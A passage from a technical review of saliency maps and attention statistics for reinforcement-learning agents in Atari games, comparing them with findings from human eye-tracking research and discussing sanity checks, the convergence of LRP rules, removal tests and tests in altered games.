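Matzen and colleagues set aside laboratory tasks like this one, in which volunteers were told not to look. Object tracking is a better test of ordinary behaviour, since people may look wherever they like. *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988) introduced the task. Several identical objects move around a screen, and the viewer has to track some of them (the targets) while ignoring the rest (the distractors). People can track about four targets.

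*Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* (Hyönä, Li and Oksama, 2019) reviews studies that recorded people's gaze as they tracked moving objects. In the first, by Fehd and Seiffert, participants tracked one or three of eight dots, which moved for 3 seconds at 15 degrees per second. On trials where participants tracked one dot correctly, their gaze was closest to it 96.0% of the time. On trials where they tracked three correctly, their gaze was closest to the centre of the triangle the dots formed 65.7% of the time, and closest to each dot only 8.5% of the time. Someone who had only the gaze recording might conclude that these participants were mostly attending to an empty part of the screen, although they were tracking the three dots. Fehd's later thesis, *Eye movement strategies during attentional tracking*, found that people don't look at the centre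 just to avoid the effort of moving their eyes.

Gaze is also a poor guide to how many objects a person is tracking. Oksama and Hyönä varied the number of targets from two to five, and the number that participants looked at stayed at about one and a half. Hyönä and colleagues suggest that viewers may follow one target with their eyes and the others in peripheral vision.

Looking at an object for longer does not necessarily mean tracking it better, either. In *An eye movement analysis of multiple object tracking in a realistic environment* (2008), Zelinsky and Neider had people track up to four of nine identical sharks in an underwater scene. Errors increased with time spent looking at the targets and decreased with time spent looking at the centre. *Examining the roles of working memory and visual attention* (2020) reports Zelinsky and Neider's suggestion that people may look at a target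 when they are in danger of losing it.

### Looking without noticing

People can also look directly at something without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can indicate cancer. In the last case, they inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, a failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found five papers that tested for it in radiology. Some of them used unexpected objects that matter to a patient's health, such as a large breast mass.

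In Daniel Memmert's 2006 gaze study, viewers counted basketball passes in a well-known video while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players. Those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it, roughly one second on average. The time viewers spent looking at the gorilla therefore could not have distinguished the two groups.

In both studies, "not noticing" means not reporting. A radiologist's visual system may well have registered a dark shape and rejected it because it did not look like a nodule. The experiments show that people can look at an object without being aware of it, but not how much processing took place.

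The eyes can even land somewhere that attention did not go first. In *Visual attention is not deployed at the endpoint of averaging saccades* (2018), participants had to move their eyes to one of two targets. When the targets were close together, the eyes sometimes landed between them. To find out where attention was just before the movement, the researchers flashed a tilted pattern for 25 milliseconds at one of the targets, between them or at one of 21 other positions, and asked which way it tilted. Attention had not gone to the point between the targets before the eyes landed there.

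Attending to a location doesn't improve every kind of perception there. Just before a saccade, people become better at judging fine detail at its target, such as the tilt of a pattern. *Presaccadic attention does not facilitate the detection of changes* (2024) found no comparable improvement in noticing changes.

### Regions, starting positions and baselines

Gaze percentages depend heavily on the size of the regions, or *areas of interest*, that researchers draw around objects. In an experiment with four targets and six distractors, Fehd and Seiffert tried two sizes of area, and Hyönä and colleagues report the resulting shares of gaze time:

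| Size of each area | Centre of the targets | Four targets together | Six distractors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 degrees | 4.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 5 degrees | 34.3% | 31.2% | 18.6% |

Using larger areas raises the centre's share of gaze from 4% to 34%, although the eye movements are the same. At both sizes, the centre gets about 1.1 times as much gaze as the four targets together. A comparison between regions of the same size can therefore stay nearly the same even when the choice of size changes every percentage about ninefold.

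The 65.7% in Fehd and Seiffert's first study came from a rule that used no fixed areas and credited gaze to the nearest dot or centre point. Gaze averaged 4.1 degrees from the centre of the targets, so much of the gaze credited to the centre was some distance from it. Hyönä and colleagues argue that this rule may have created the apparent dominance of the centre. Later studies that used fixed areas found only about 4% to 30% of gaze on the centre. Oksama and Hyönä found 7% on the centre of the targets and 48% on blank screen outside both that point and the centre of the screen.

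Choosing a point in the empty space to compare with gaze also requires a theory of what the viewer is doing. Looking at the centre of the targets would suggest that viewers group them into one imaginary shape. Lukavský compared this point with one chosen to keep the targets distinguishable from nearby distractors. Viewers spent 7.7% of gaze time on the centre and 12.2% on the other point, which suggests that people look where they are least likely to confuse the dots.

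Computing an attention statistic for an agent involves similar choices. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the strongest gradients in Breakout just beside the ball, so the ball's share of the saliency will depend on whether the region counted as the ball stops at its edge or includes a margin. Researchers could report the share for several margins with almost no extra work.

Where people look also depends on where their gaze starts. In *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing*, Arizpe, Kravitz and colleagues (2012) had 20 people study 40 faces and later pick them out from a set of 80. Before each face appeared, participants looked at the centre of where its features would be, or at a point above, below, left or right of them. Over the next five fixations, they tended to look at the features furthest from that starting point. Many studies report that people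 look more at the left eye of a face than at the right, but participants who started from the left did the reverse. The effect of turning a face upside down also varied with the starting position. Arizpe and colleagues therefore urge great caution in treating the exact location of fixations as a sign of what information people use.

A Pong agent has no starting gaze position, but irrelevant factors may also affect its saliency. A common first layer for Atari networks covers the frame with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, spaced 4 pixels apart. A pixel in the middle of the frame belongs to four patches, while a pixel in the corner belongs to only one. Fewer neurons therefore receive an object at the edge, which might lower its saliency. Measuring the saliency of the same object at different positions in the frame, using an untrained network, would show whether this happens.

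Even random behaviour can produce patterns that look meaningful. Kliegl and colleagues describe a simulation that placed fixations on a text almost at random, keeping only the lengths of the jumps between them realistic. Long words still got more gaze time, because fixations were more likely to land on them. The correlation between word length and gaze time was 0.47 when averaged over two simulations and 0.77 over eight, so averaging made the artefact look stronger. An effect of word length should therefore exceed what the simulation produces, not just differ from zero. For attention statistics, the corresponding baseline is an untrained network, or the uniform map that gave the bricks 99% in the Breakout example.

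Their own recordings, of six people reading 1,192 words of a Camus novel, also show how hard it is to separate the effects of correlated properties. Words with many syllables tend to be rare, and the two properties correlated at 0.62. Syllable count accounted for 32% of the variation in gaze time when it entered the analysis first, but only 5% when rarity did. The ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong are an extreme case of the same problem, which Delfosse and colleagues avoided by hiding the paddle.

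Eye-tracking methodologists now advise researchers to state the link they assume between gaze and the mind. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers say whether they are describing eye movements or using them as a proxy for something else, and explain how their theory leads to their predictions. Hooge and colleagues warn that when a field stops discussing a proxy, newcomers may mistake it for what it stands for. They give the example of pupil size, where researchers often treat the eye tracker's signal as the pupil's actual size, although the pupil looks smaller to the camera when the eye turns away.

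Something similar has happened with saliency. When 60% of the LRP relevance on labelled objects falls on the bricks, saying that the agent gives them 60% of its attention adds a psychological claim to a computed result and leaves out the reasoning. That reasoning might be that relevance on the bricks reflects dependence on them, that this dependence affects the agent's actions, and that agents with more of it should therefore lose more reward when the bricks change. The last step is a prediction that could be false, and Beylier and colleagues tested it by recolouring the bricks.

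### Does resemblance to human gaze validate a saliency map?

Agreement with human gaze can make an agent's saliency map seem correct, for example when skilled players look at the ball and the map highlights it. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; published 2021) measured how closely human gaze and agents' saliency maps agree.

Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and computed their saliency maps with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. The human data were eye-tracking recordings of people playing the same games at a slowed pace. These recordings do not cover all the frames of interest, because agents get into situations that skilled people avoid. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict human gaze and compared the agents' maps with its predictions.

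Training raised the average correlation between agent saliency and predicted human gaze from 0.170 to 0.320. More than half of the final correlation therefore existed before the agents had learned anything about the games. Guo and colleagues explain that untrained networks are sensitive to conspicuous features of an image, which presumably attract human eyes as well. The trained agents' saliency maps were also closer to human gaze than to two control maps, one of motion and one of conspicuous colours, edges and brightness.

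A correlation of 0.320 is still modest. Part of the shortfall may come from the gaze predictor, whose output correlated at 0.562 with held-out human recordings. But the maps of agents trained from different random starting points correlated with each other at 0.924, so they closely share a pattern that mostly differs from human gaze.

Similarity to human gaze rose with the game score during training, and the two had an average correlation of 0.813. This is limited evidence of a link between them, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the score. Guo and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, between finished agents from several algorithms, and found an average correlation of 0.631 across five games.

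They recognised that gaze reveals only overt attention, and that an agent should not lose marks for attending to something a person monitors covertly. For this reason they added a second measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

KL = Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

where Qᵢ is the human map's share at pixel i, Pᵢ is the agent's share, and 0 means perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues say that it penalises an agent only for neglecting places where people look. That isn't quite true, because each map has to sum to one. Suppose the human map is entirely on the ball. An agent whose map is also entirely on the ball gets 0. An agent that divides its saliency equally between the ball and its own paddle gets log 2, or about 0.69, although it has not neglected the ball and has good reason to depend on the paddle.

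An agent's saliency can also differ from human gaze because the agent stores information differently. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents trained to value distant reward highly had more saliency on the oxygen gauge. People rarely look at such displays, and Guo and colleagues suggest that they remember the reading and check it from time to time. The gauge matters for survival, so relying on it isn't an obvious mistake. But agents trained to value distant reward somewhat less had more human-like saliency maps and scored 15% higher, so the human pattern may have been better in this game.

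An agent whose saliency map resembles human gaze can still make bad decisions. Guo and colleagues compared the two in frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps resembled human gaze less than usual, which the researchers interpret as a failure to attend to the right objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the resemblance increased. One agent's map highlighted a nearby ghost, as the human map did, and the agent ran into it. Guo and colleagues conclude that such agents attend to the right objects but choose the wrong actions. Another possibility is that a nearby enemy draws both maps to the same small area, whatever the agent has learned about enemies.

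Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay*, derive attention maps for people and agents in the same way, from recorded play in five Atari games, so they avoid comparing the results of two quite different instruments. One network proposes a map of the important parts of a frame. Features from those parts remain, and features from another, randomly chosen moment of play replace the rest. A second network predicts the player's action from the mixture. Both networks train together, with a penalty for large maps that shrinks the map towards the parts needed to predict the action.

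They then compared these maps with a model of human gaze over the preceding three seconds. Their alignment score is the proportion of predicted gaze inside the map divided by the proportion of the screen that the map covers, so a randomly placed map would score 1. Maps from human play scored 4.40 and maps from agent play scored 3.55. Both scores are well above 1, but a map that always highlighted the centre of the play area might also score above 1, because human gaze and the human maps both favoured the centre.

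The score also favours small maps, and the human maps tended to be smaller. If a human map covered 5% of the screen and an agent map covered 10%, scores of 4.40 and 3.55 would mean that the human map contained 22% of the predicted gaze and the agent map about 36%. The agent map would score lower despite containing more of the predicted gaze.

Krauss and Yairi conclude that their method reveals covert attention in people. Even a perfect match between their maps and gaze could not establish this, because covert attention is the part of attention that gaze does not show, and they acknowledge that no true label for it exists. Their maps also show which information is enough to predict a player's actions, which may differ from the information the player used. In Pong, for example, the method might highlight the opponent's paddle for a player who only followed the ball. For the Seaquest agent,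 the second network predicted fewer than half of the actions correctly even when given the whole frame, so that map is weak evidence about the agent's decisions.

An agent's saliency map may also differ from human gaze because the agent has found a useful cue. In the racing game Enduro, the agent's map included distant mountains that the human map left out, and Krauss and Yairi suggest that the agent may use them to steer through curves. Moving the mountains would test this, whereas in a comparison with human gaze they only count as a mismatch. Human gaze is more useful for suggesting which objects to test than for deciding whether a saliency map is correct.

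### Which lessons apply to agents?

The lessons about regions, baselines and stated assumptions apply almost unchanged to saliency, because they concern adding up scores over parts of an image. Rayner's defence of gaze does not support trusting saliency maps, because it relies on people having to point their eyes at whatever they want to examine, and an agent that receives the whole frame has no such need. Saliency maps therefore need their own evidence.

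The object-tracking studies give reason not to treat a low saliency score as proof that an agent ignores something. This caution applies more strongly to agents than to people because people, unlike agents, see poorly whatever they do not look at.

Inattentional blindness applies only partly to saliency maps. The radiologists looked at the gorilla, but it had no effect on their reports. High saliency on a perturbation map means that blurring the object changed the agent's action scores, so the agent wasn't completely blind to it. The radiologists' gaze is more like the agent's input, which can contain an object that has no effect on the network.

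Percentages also mean different things for people and agents. A person's eyes can point at only one place at a time, so looking longer at one object leaves less time for the others. Covert attention has limits too. When Posner and colleagues gave people two likely positions for a light, with another position between them, people reacted about as slowly to a light at the second most likely position as to one at an unlikely position. By contrast, an agent's attention shares add up to 100% because researchers divide by the total. If an agent learns to use its paddle's position as well as the ball's, the ball's share can fall even though its influence on the action stays the same.

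Some agents have something like gaze. Krauss and Yairi mention "active vision" agents, which take extra actions to choose what they observe. Researchers can record these glimpses as behaviour, and the distinction between overt and covert attention applies to such agents fairly directly. For example, an agent might look at the ball while still acting on an earlier glimpse of the opponent's paddle.

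## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

An edge detector marks the outlines in an image. It has no learned weights, yet its output for a photograph can look very much like a saliency map. If a saliency method did little more than find edges, it would highlight the ball and paddles in Pong whatever the agent had learned. An attention statistic based on that method would then provide information only about the screen, not the agent.

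### Replacing learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by computing a saliency map for a trained network, replacing its learned weights with random ones, and computing the map again for the same image. The random weights destroy what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

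They tried this on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backward but sets negative values to zero along the way, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the original code that had kept these maps identical for early layers. In their own experiments, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer.

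Some methods gave mixed results, including gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Its map of a photographed bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The absolute values of the scores stayed similar, but their signs became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This matters because attention statistics often discard the sign. For example, Beylier and colleagues take absolute values when they build profiles from gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation.

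Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise answers unrelated to the images. Gradient maps again changed, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The nearest equivalent for agents is the two-ball Pong experiment, in which similar-looking games with different rewards produced almost completely separate h-profiles. So the h-profile depends on something the agents learned, although the experiment doesn't show which layers it depends on.

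### Disputes over the test

A saliency map can stay the same when the network's weights are randomized and still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct map for a random network may therefore highlight the digit, just as a correct map for the trained network does, because the random network has nothing else to respond to.

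Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one, the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the input was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. The guided backpropagation maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network covered both photographs. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the choice of task caused some of the original failures, and that the test may be too weak to show which method is better.

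Their experiments don't rule out that guided backpropagation ignores part of what the network has learned, because they compared trained networks with completely random ones. A map could depend on the early layers but not the last layer, as Sixt and colleagues found.

The same argument applies to Pong, where the screen contains little besides the ball, the paddles and the scores. Greydanus and colleagues made maps of agents at several stages of training and found that saliency in Pong shifted only slightly towards the ball, while the changes in Breakout and Space Invaders were easier to see. The small shift in Pong isn't evidence against their method if there was little else for an untrained network to respond to. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more generally that a failed test reflects a combination of method, network and task.

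Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising the network from the top down. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, summarise their argument that this order tends to preserve the scale of the network's activity, so neurons with large activations keep making large contributions. A map may then stay similar because much of the activity it describes has stayed similar. Binder and colleagues also found that the methods that do best on randomisation tests do not always do best when researchers remove the highlighted pixels and measure the effect. Hedström and colleagues (2024) propose refining the test by averaging over samples, so that noise in the maps affects the result less.

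Saliency maps can also pass the randomisation test without explaining what the model sees. For example, if a program used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and coloured the pixels accordingly, its maps would change completely with the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier changed a great deal under randomisation, and infers from this that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test doesn't establish that.

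### Tests on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the cascading test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They used 1,000 game states from each game and compared five perturbation methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square at a time with a fixed colour.
- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
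- RISE hides many random parts of the image and averages the results.
- LIME deletes patches of similar pixels and fits a simple model to the effects.
- SARFA measures how a perturbation changes the preference for one particular action.

Most of these maps depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods do. LIME looked insensitive on one of three similarity measures, probably because its patches have the same edges whatever the weights are.

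Noise Sensitivity was the exception, since randomising the output layer changed its maps relatively little. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. The result barely changed when they covered the patch with black instead of blurring it. But when they measured only the change in the chosen action's score, instead of the squared change over all actions, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

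A short calculation shows why the squared change could have this effect. Let Δ be the change that a blurred patch causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be an output layer for m actions, with random weights of mean zero and variance s². The expected squared change in the outputs is

E ‖WΔ‖² = m · s² · ‖Δ‖²

This is proportional to the size of the disturbance in the hidden layer. A random output layer will therefore produce roughly the same map as a learned one, unless the learned layer responds much more to some kinds of disturbance than to others. The change in a single action's score depends on that action's weights, so it varies more between output layers.

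### Why the z-plus rule loses the later layers

The Atari and Pong h-profiles come from a form of LRP that has a different problem with later layers. The basic LRP rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs according to their contributions, which may be positive or negative. The z-plus rule, also called LRP α1β0, uses only the positive contributions:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁺

where (·)⁺ means that negative values become zero. Sixt and colleagues prove that, as layers accumulate, maps made with this rule depend less and less on the layers nearest the output.

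For any one image, applying the rule to a layer means multiplying by a matrix Z that has no negative entries. Each column of Z lists the shares in which one neuron passes its relevance down, so the column sums to 1. If Z₁ belongs to the layer next to the pixels and r is the relevance at the top, the map is

map = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ r

Consider a toy network with two neurons per layer and only two inputs, the ball and the bricks. Semicolons separate the rows, and the first row of Z₁ holds the shares that go to the ball:

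Z₁ = [0.7  0.4 ; 0.3  0.6]

Z₂ = [0.8  0.3 ; 0.2  0.7]

Z₃ = [0.6  0.2 ; 0.4  0.8]

With Z₁ alone, the ball gets 70% of the first neuron's relevance and 40% of the second's. One layer higher, the first neuron passes 80% of its relevance to the first of these neurons and 20% to the second, so the ball gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 of the higher neuron's relevance.

| Layers included | Ball's share from the first neuron | Ball's share from the second neuron | Difference |
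|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Z₁Z₂ | 64% | 49% | 15 points |
| Z₁Z₂Z₃ | 58% | 52% | 6 points |

Under this rule, the ball's share stays between 52% and 58% for any output layer. Even if "up" depended only on the first neuron and "down" only on the second, their maps would be nearly the same.

The proof generalises this. If we draw the columns of Z₁ as arrows, none of them has a negative component. Multiplying by Z₂ replaces them with weighted averages of the old arrows, so every new arrow lies between the old ones and the widest angle can't grow. Sixt and colleagues follow the cosine of that widest angle from layer to layer. It never decreases and can't exceed 1, so it must approach a limit. They show that the limit is 1, which means that all the arrows end up pointing the same way, provided that the matrices themselves settle towards a limit in which no column is zero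 and no two columns are orthogonal. The product is then a rank-1 matrix, one whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c:

C = c γᵀ, so C r = (γᵀr) c

The map is c multiplied by a number, whatever relevance r comes from the layers above, and that number cancels out when researchers convert the map to shares.

The theorem is about infinitely many layers, but convergence can be fast. In simulations, the product of random positive matrices converged to a single direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. In VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 16 layers of weights, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were almost identical.

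The basic LRP rule does not converge in this way, because negative entries can make the columns more different again. If Z₃ in the toy network were [1.5  −0.5 ; −0.5  1.5], the ball's shares would be 71.5% and 41.5%, a difference of 30 percentage points instead of 6.

### How much this matters for a small Atari network

Beylier and colleagues' networks have three convolutional layers, one dense layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. The output layer affects an h-profile only by weighting the dense neurons' separate maps. If all these maps had converged to the same shape, the weights would not change the objects' shares.

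Complete convergence is unlikely in these networks because a neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only one patch of the image and can pass relevance only to that patch. Neurons whose patches don't overlap have orthogonal columns, which is one of the cases the theorem excludes. In the toy network, if the first neuron received input only from the ball and the second only from the bricks, Z would be [1  0 ; 0  1], and multiplying by it would change nothing.

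In the standard Atari network, a neuron in the last convolutional layer covers 36 by 36 pixels of an 84 by 84 frame. The dense layer can therefore direct relevance towards the part of the screen with the ball or the part with the bricks. The early layers could largely determine how the relevance divides within such a region. Sixt and colleagues saw this pattern in VGG-16 when they applied the basic rule to the dense layers and the z-plus rule to the convolutional ones. Randomising the weights mostly made whole areas of the maps stronger or weaker, without highlighting different details.

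One of their results seems more worrying. In a network with four convolutional and two dense layers, about the size of an Atari agent, they started the z-plus rule from two random sets of relevance values. By the first layers, the median cosine similarity between the two sets was above 0.999999. However, they compared the sets separately at each position in the image. The result therefore shows that the mix of features at each position had converged. It doesn't show whether the division of relevance between positions had also converged, and an object's share measures that division.

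The Pong agents also provide some evidence. The 2024 study found separate neurons for balls alone and for balls with a paddle. It probably used the same rule, and if so, the neurons' maps had not all become the same.

The convergence result is therefore a good reason to distrust how an h-profile divides relevance between objects that are close together, such as a ball about to hit a paddle. It is also a reason to doubt that the profile specifically explains the agent's choice of action. But it can't explain why the algorithms differ in attention to the bricks, because all the agents received identical frames, so the difference must come from their weights. The weights responsible may be mainly in the early layers, in which case the profile would show that a network has learned to detect bricks, but not how much this affects its actions. The recolouring experiment provided evidence of that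 effect.

The simulated arm is a harder case. Its network has more dense layers, and Beylier and colleagues use LRP α2β1 for this task. This rule includes some negative contributions, but Sixt and colleagues found that it also converges.

Beylier and colleagues do not report a cascading randomisation test. Their training curves begin with untrained networks, so they compare learned weights with random ones, but only for the whole network at once. Randomising only the output layer of the trained Breakout agents and recomputing their profiles would show how much the brick share depends on that layer, without further training.

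### Why a map can ignore random weights and still find important pixels

Guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule do poorly on randomisation tests, yet removing the pixels they highlight often greatly changes a network's prediction. Zheng and colleagues attribute both results to the methods' filtering out of negative terms, which makes the map resemble the input.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness 1 and 0. We can draw it as an arrow pointing right. A neuron is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the image. Suppose three active neurons have weight vectors of length 1 pointing right, 45 degrees up and 45 degrees down, and the signals coming back to them from the output are 0.5, 1 and −1. An ordinary gradient multiplies each vector by its signal and adds the results, giving (0.5, 1.41), about 70 degrees away from the image. Without the negative signal,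 the sum is (1.21, 0.71), about 30 degrees away. With many random neurons and no negative signals, the remaining deviations cancel and the sum points almost exactly along the image. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer and test their account on deeper networks.

New random weights don't disturb this process, because the active neurons are still those whose weights point towards the image. According to Zheng and colleagues, the map shows which input information passes through the network, and deleting the pixels it highlights removes that information. They say such maps should be read as showing the input information used in a decision, not as a score for each input.

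This weakens removal tests as evidence about game-playing agents. On a mostly black screen, a map that merely resembled the picture would highlight the ball, paddles and scores. Deleting those pixels would ruin any agent's play, so the map would do well on the test without containing anything specific to that agent. The h-profile partly avoids this problem because its first-layer rule ignores pixel brightness, but its higher layers still use the z-plus rule.

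### Inputs unlike anything in training

Atrey and colleagues' warning about images unlike anything in training applies to removal tests as well as to perturbation maps.

Huber and colleagues measured how much the type of alteration matters. They began with a frame that was completely black or full of random noise, and restored the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time. If the map has found the important pixels, the agent's output should recover early, which gives a high score. These are the results for Occlusion Sensitivity in Ms. Pac-Man, using the predicted reward for the chosen action:

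| How the map was made | Score when restoring a black frame | Score when restoring a noise frame |
|---|---|---|
| Covering squares with black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Covering squares with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map, for comparison | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version did well on one test and worse than a random map on the other. Blurring didn't solve the problem, since it worked better on noise frames than on black ones. Some agents predicted more reward from a completely altered frame than from the real one. Huber and colleagues recommend deciding on a specific question before choosing a method. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the background is black, covering something with black roughly tests what would happen if it were absent.

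Huber and colleagues also found that the best method depended on which part of the agent's output they measured. SARFA was best for finding what influenced the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity was better for the overall prediction of reward. Suppose that covering the ball raises the predicted reward for "up" by 2 and lowers it for "down" by 2, while covering the score raises both by 2. Only the ball affects which action is better. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that the researchers inspected, every method except SARFA often highlighted the score display.

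Medical imaging has the same difficulty. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of saliency and recorded the model's confidence, so a lower average confidence meant a better map. When they replaced patches with extreme black values, a random order scored 0.355 and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. Black patches seem to have disrupted the model wherever they were. When they instead excluded patches from the attention computation, the random order scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336.

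Most Atari agents use convolutional networks, which have no attention computation from which to exclude a patch. The best substitute is still to change the game's own state.

### When methods disagree

The two best methods in the MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, tied at 0.336 but produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion. A good score on a removal test therefore doesn't identify one correct map.

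For attention statistics, it matters more whether changing the method alters the comparison between agents. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four models that navigate buildings from camera images and written instructions. At 200 decision points, the researchers marked the image regions that seemed important for the next move. They compared these regions with maps from a perturbation method and from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a corrupted input to the real one. The table shows what proportion of the most salient 1% of pixels fell inside the marked regions.

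| Model | Perturbation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 |

CorrectNav ranks first with both methods, but NaVILA ranks last with perturbation and second with integrated gradients. Which model appears to rely least on the marked regions therefore depends on the method. The differences between models are fairly small for integrated gradients, so the order could change with more data.

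Makowski and colleagues suggest that the gradient maps are more diffuse because gradients weaken as they pass back through such a large model. If so, perturbation would be the better method here. Perturbation maps also match human judgement more closely, but this doesn't prove that the method is better, since a model may rely on things that people would not mark.

Neither Makowski and colleagues nor Poolpol and colleagues measured how closely the methods' maps agree. Comparing each map with human markings can't replace that measurement, because two maps that each have half their salient pixels inside the marked region could be identical or have no salient pixels in common.

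### What repetition with other methods establishes

Sixt and colleagues found that neither gradient methods nor methods that only alter the input have the convergence problem. Gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation all reproduced the heavy attention to bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents, so the z-plus rule can't have produced that finding. This answers the most obvious objection to using LRP.

However, the three repetitions are not independent. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its agreement with the gradient method adds little evidence. All the profiles also use the same object labels and sum saliency over the same pixels. If the brick wall's size inflates its share of the saliency, it could do so in all of them.

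The three repetitions also stop at the last hidden layer, so randomising the output layer would not change them. The LRP profile uses the output layer, but through a rule that may weaken that layer's influence. Agreement among the four methods is therefore good evidence that information about the bricks reaches the last hidden layer, but much weaker evidence about how the output layer uses it.

When the methods give different results, as they did for the displayed score in the custom Pong games, counting how many produced each result won't show which is right. In the Pong case, it took an experiment on the game to find out.

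## Do attention statistics predict how an agent responds to changed conditions?

An attention statistic would be most useful if it could predict, without an experiment, how an agent will behave when its surroundings change. Beylier and colleagues hope that attention profiles will eventually predict robustness and generalisation. Researchers had rarely checked such predictions when Atrey and colleagues did their survey, in which only three of the 46 claims came with further evidence.

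Annasamy and Sycara's saliency maps led to two good experiments. The maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and followed the old path. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left. When they inverted the aliens' triangular formation, the agent kept shooting from there and failed to clear them.

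Atrey and colleagues describe the third piece of evidence as additional saliency samples, but the passage they quote also reports a check on behaviour. A Seaquest agent seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen was low, and in actual play it died mostly of suffocation. These three cases can't show how often such suspicions are right, because researchers probably follow up the most promising ones.

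### Three tests in altered games

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests on A2C agents. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They wrote each claim in the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B" to make it testable. They computed gradient maps, perturbation maps and "object saliency", which masks a whole object and measures the change in the network's output.

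The first test, in Breakout, was of the claim that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when the whole wall of bricks moves sideways. Instead, its saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. The paddle happened to be on the right, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

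They conclude that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general. However, the test measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the agent might still hit the moved tunnel. The test does show that the tunnel's saliency depends on its position, which is a good reason not to infer a tunnel-aiming strategy from the saliency map.

The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Because the game runs the same way every time, the agent might have been using the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples. Reward changed in all four cases, typically because the agent died early, but the score's saliency changed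 over time almost as it did in the normal game. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in the score's saliency.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
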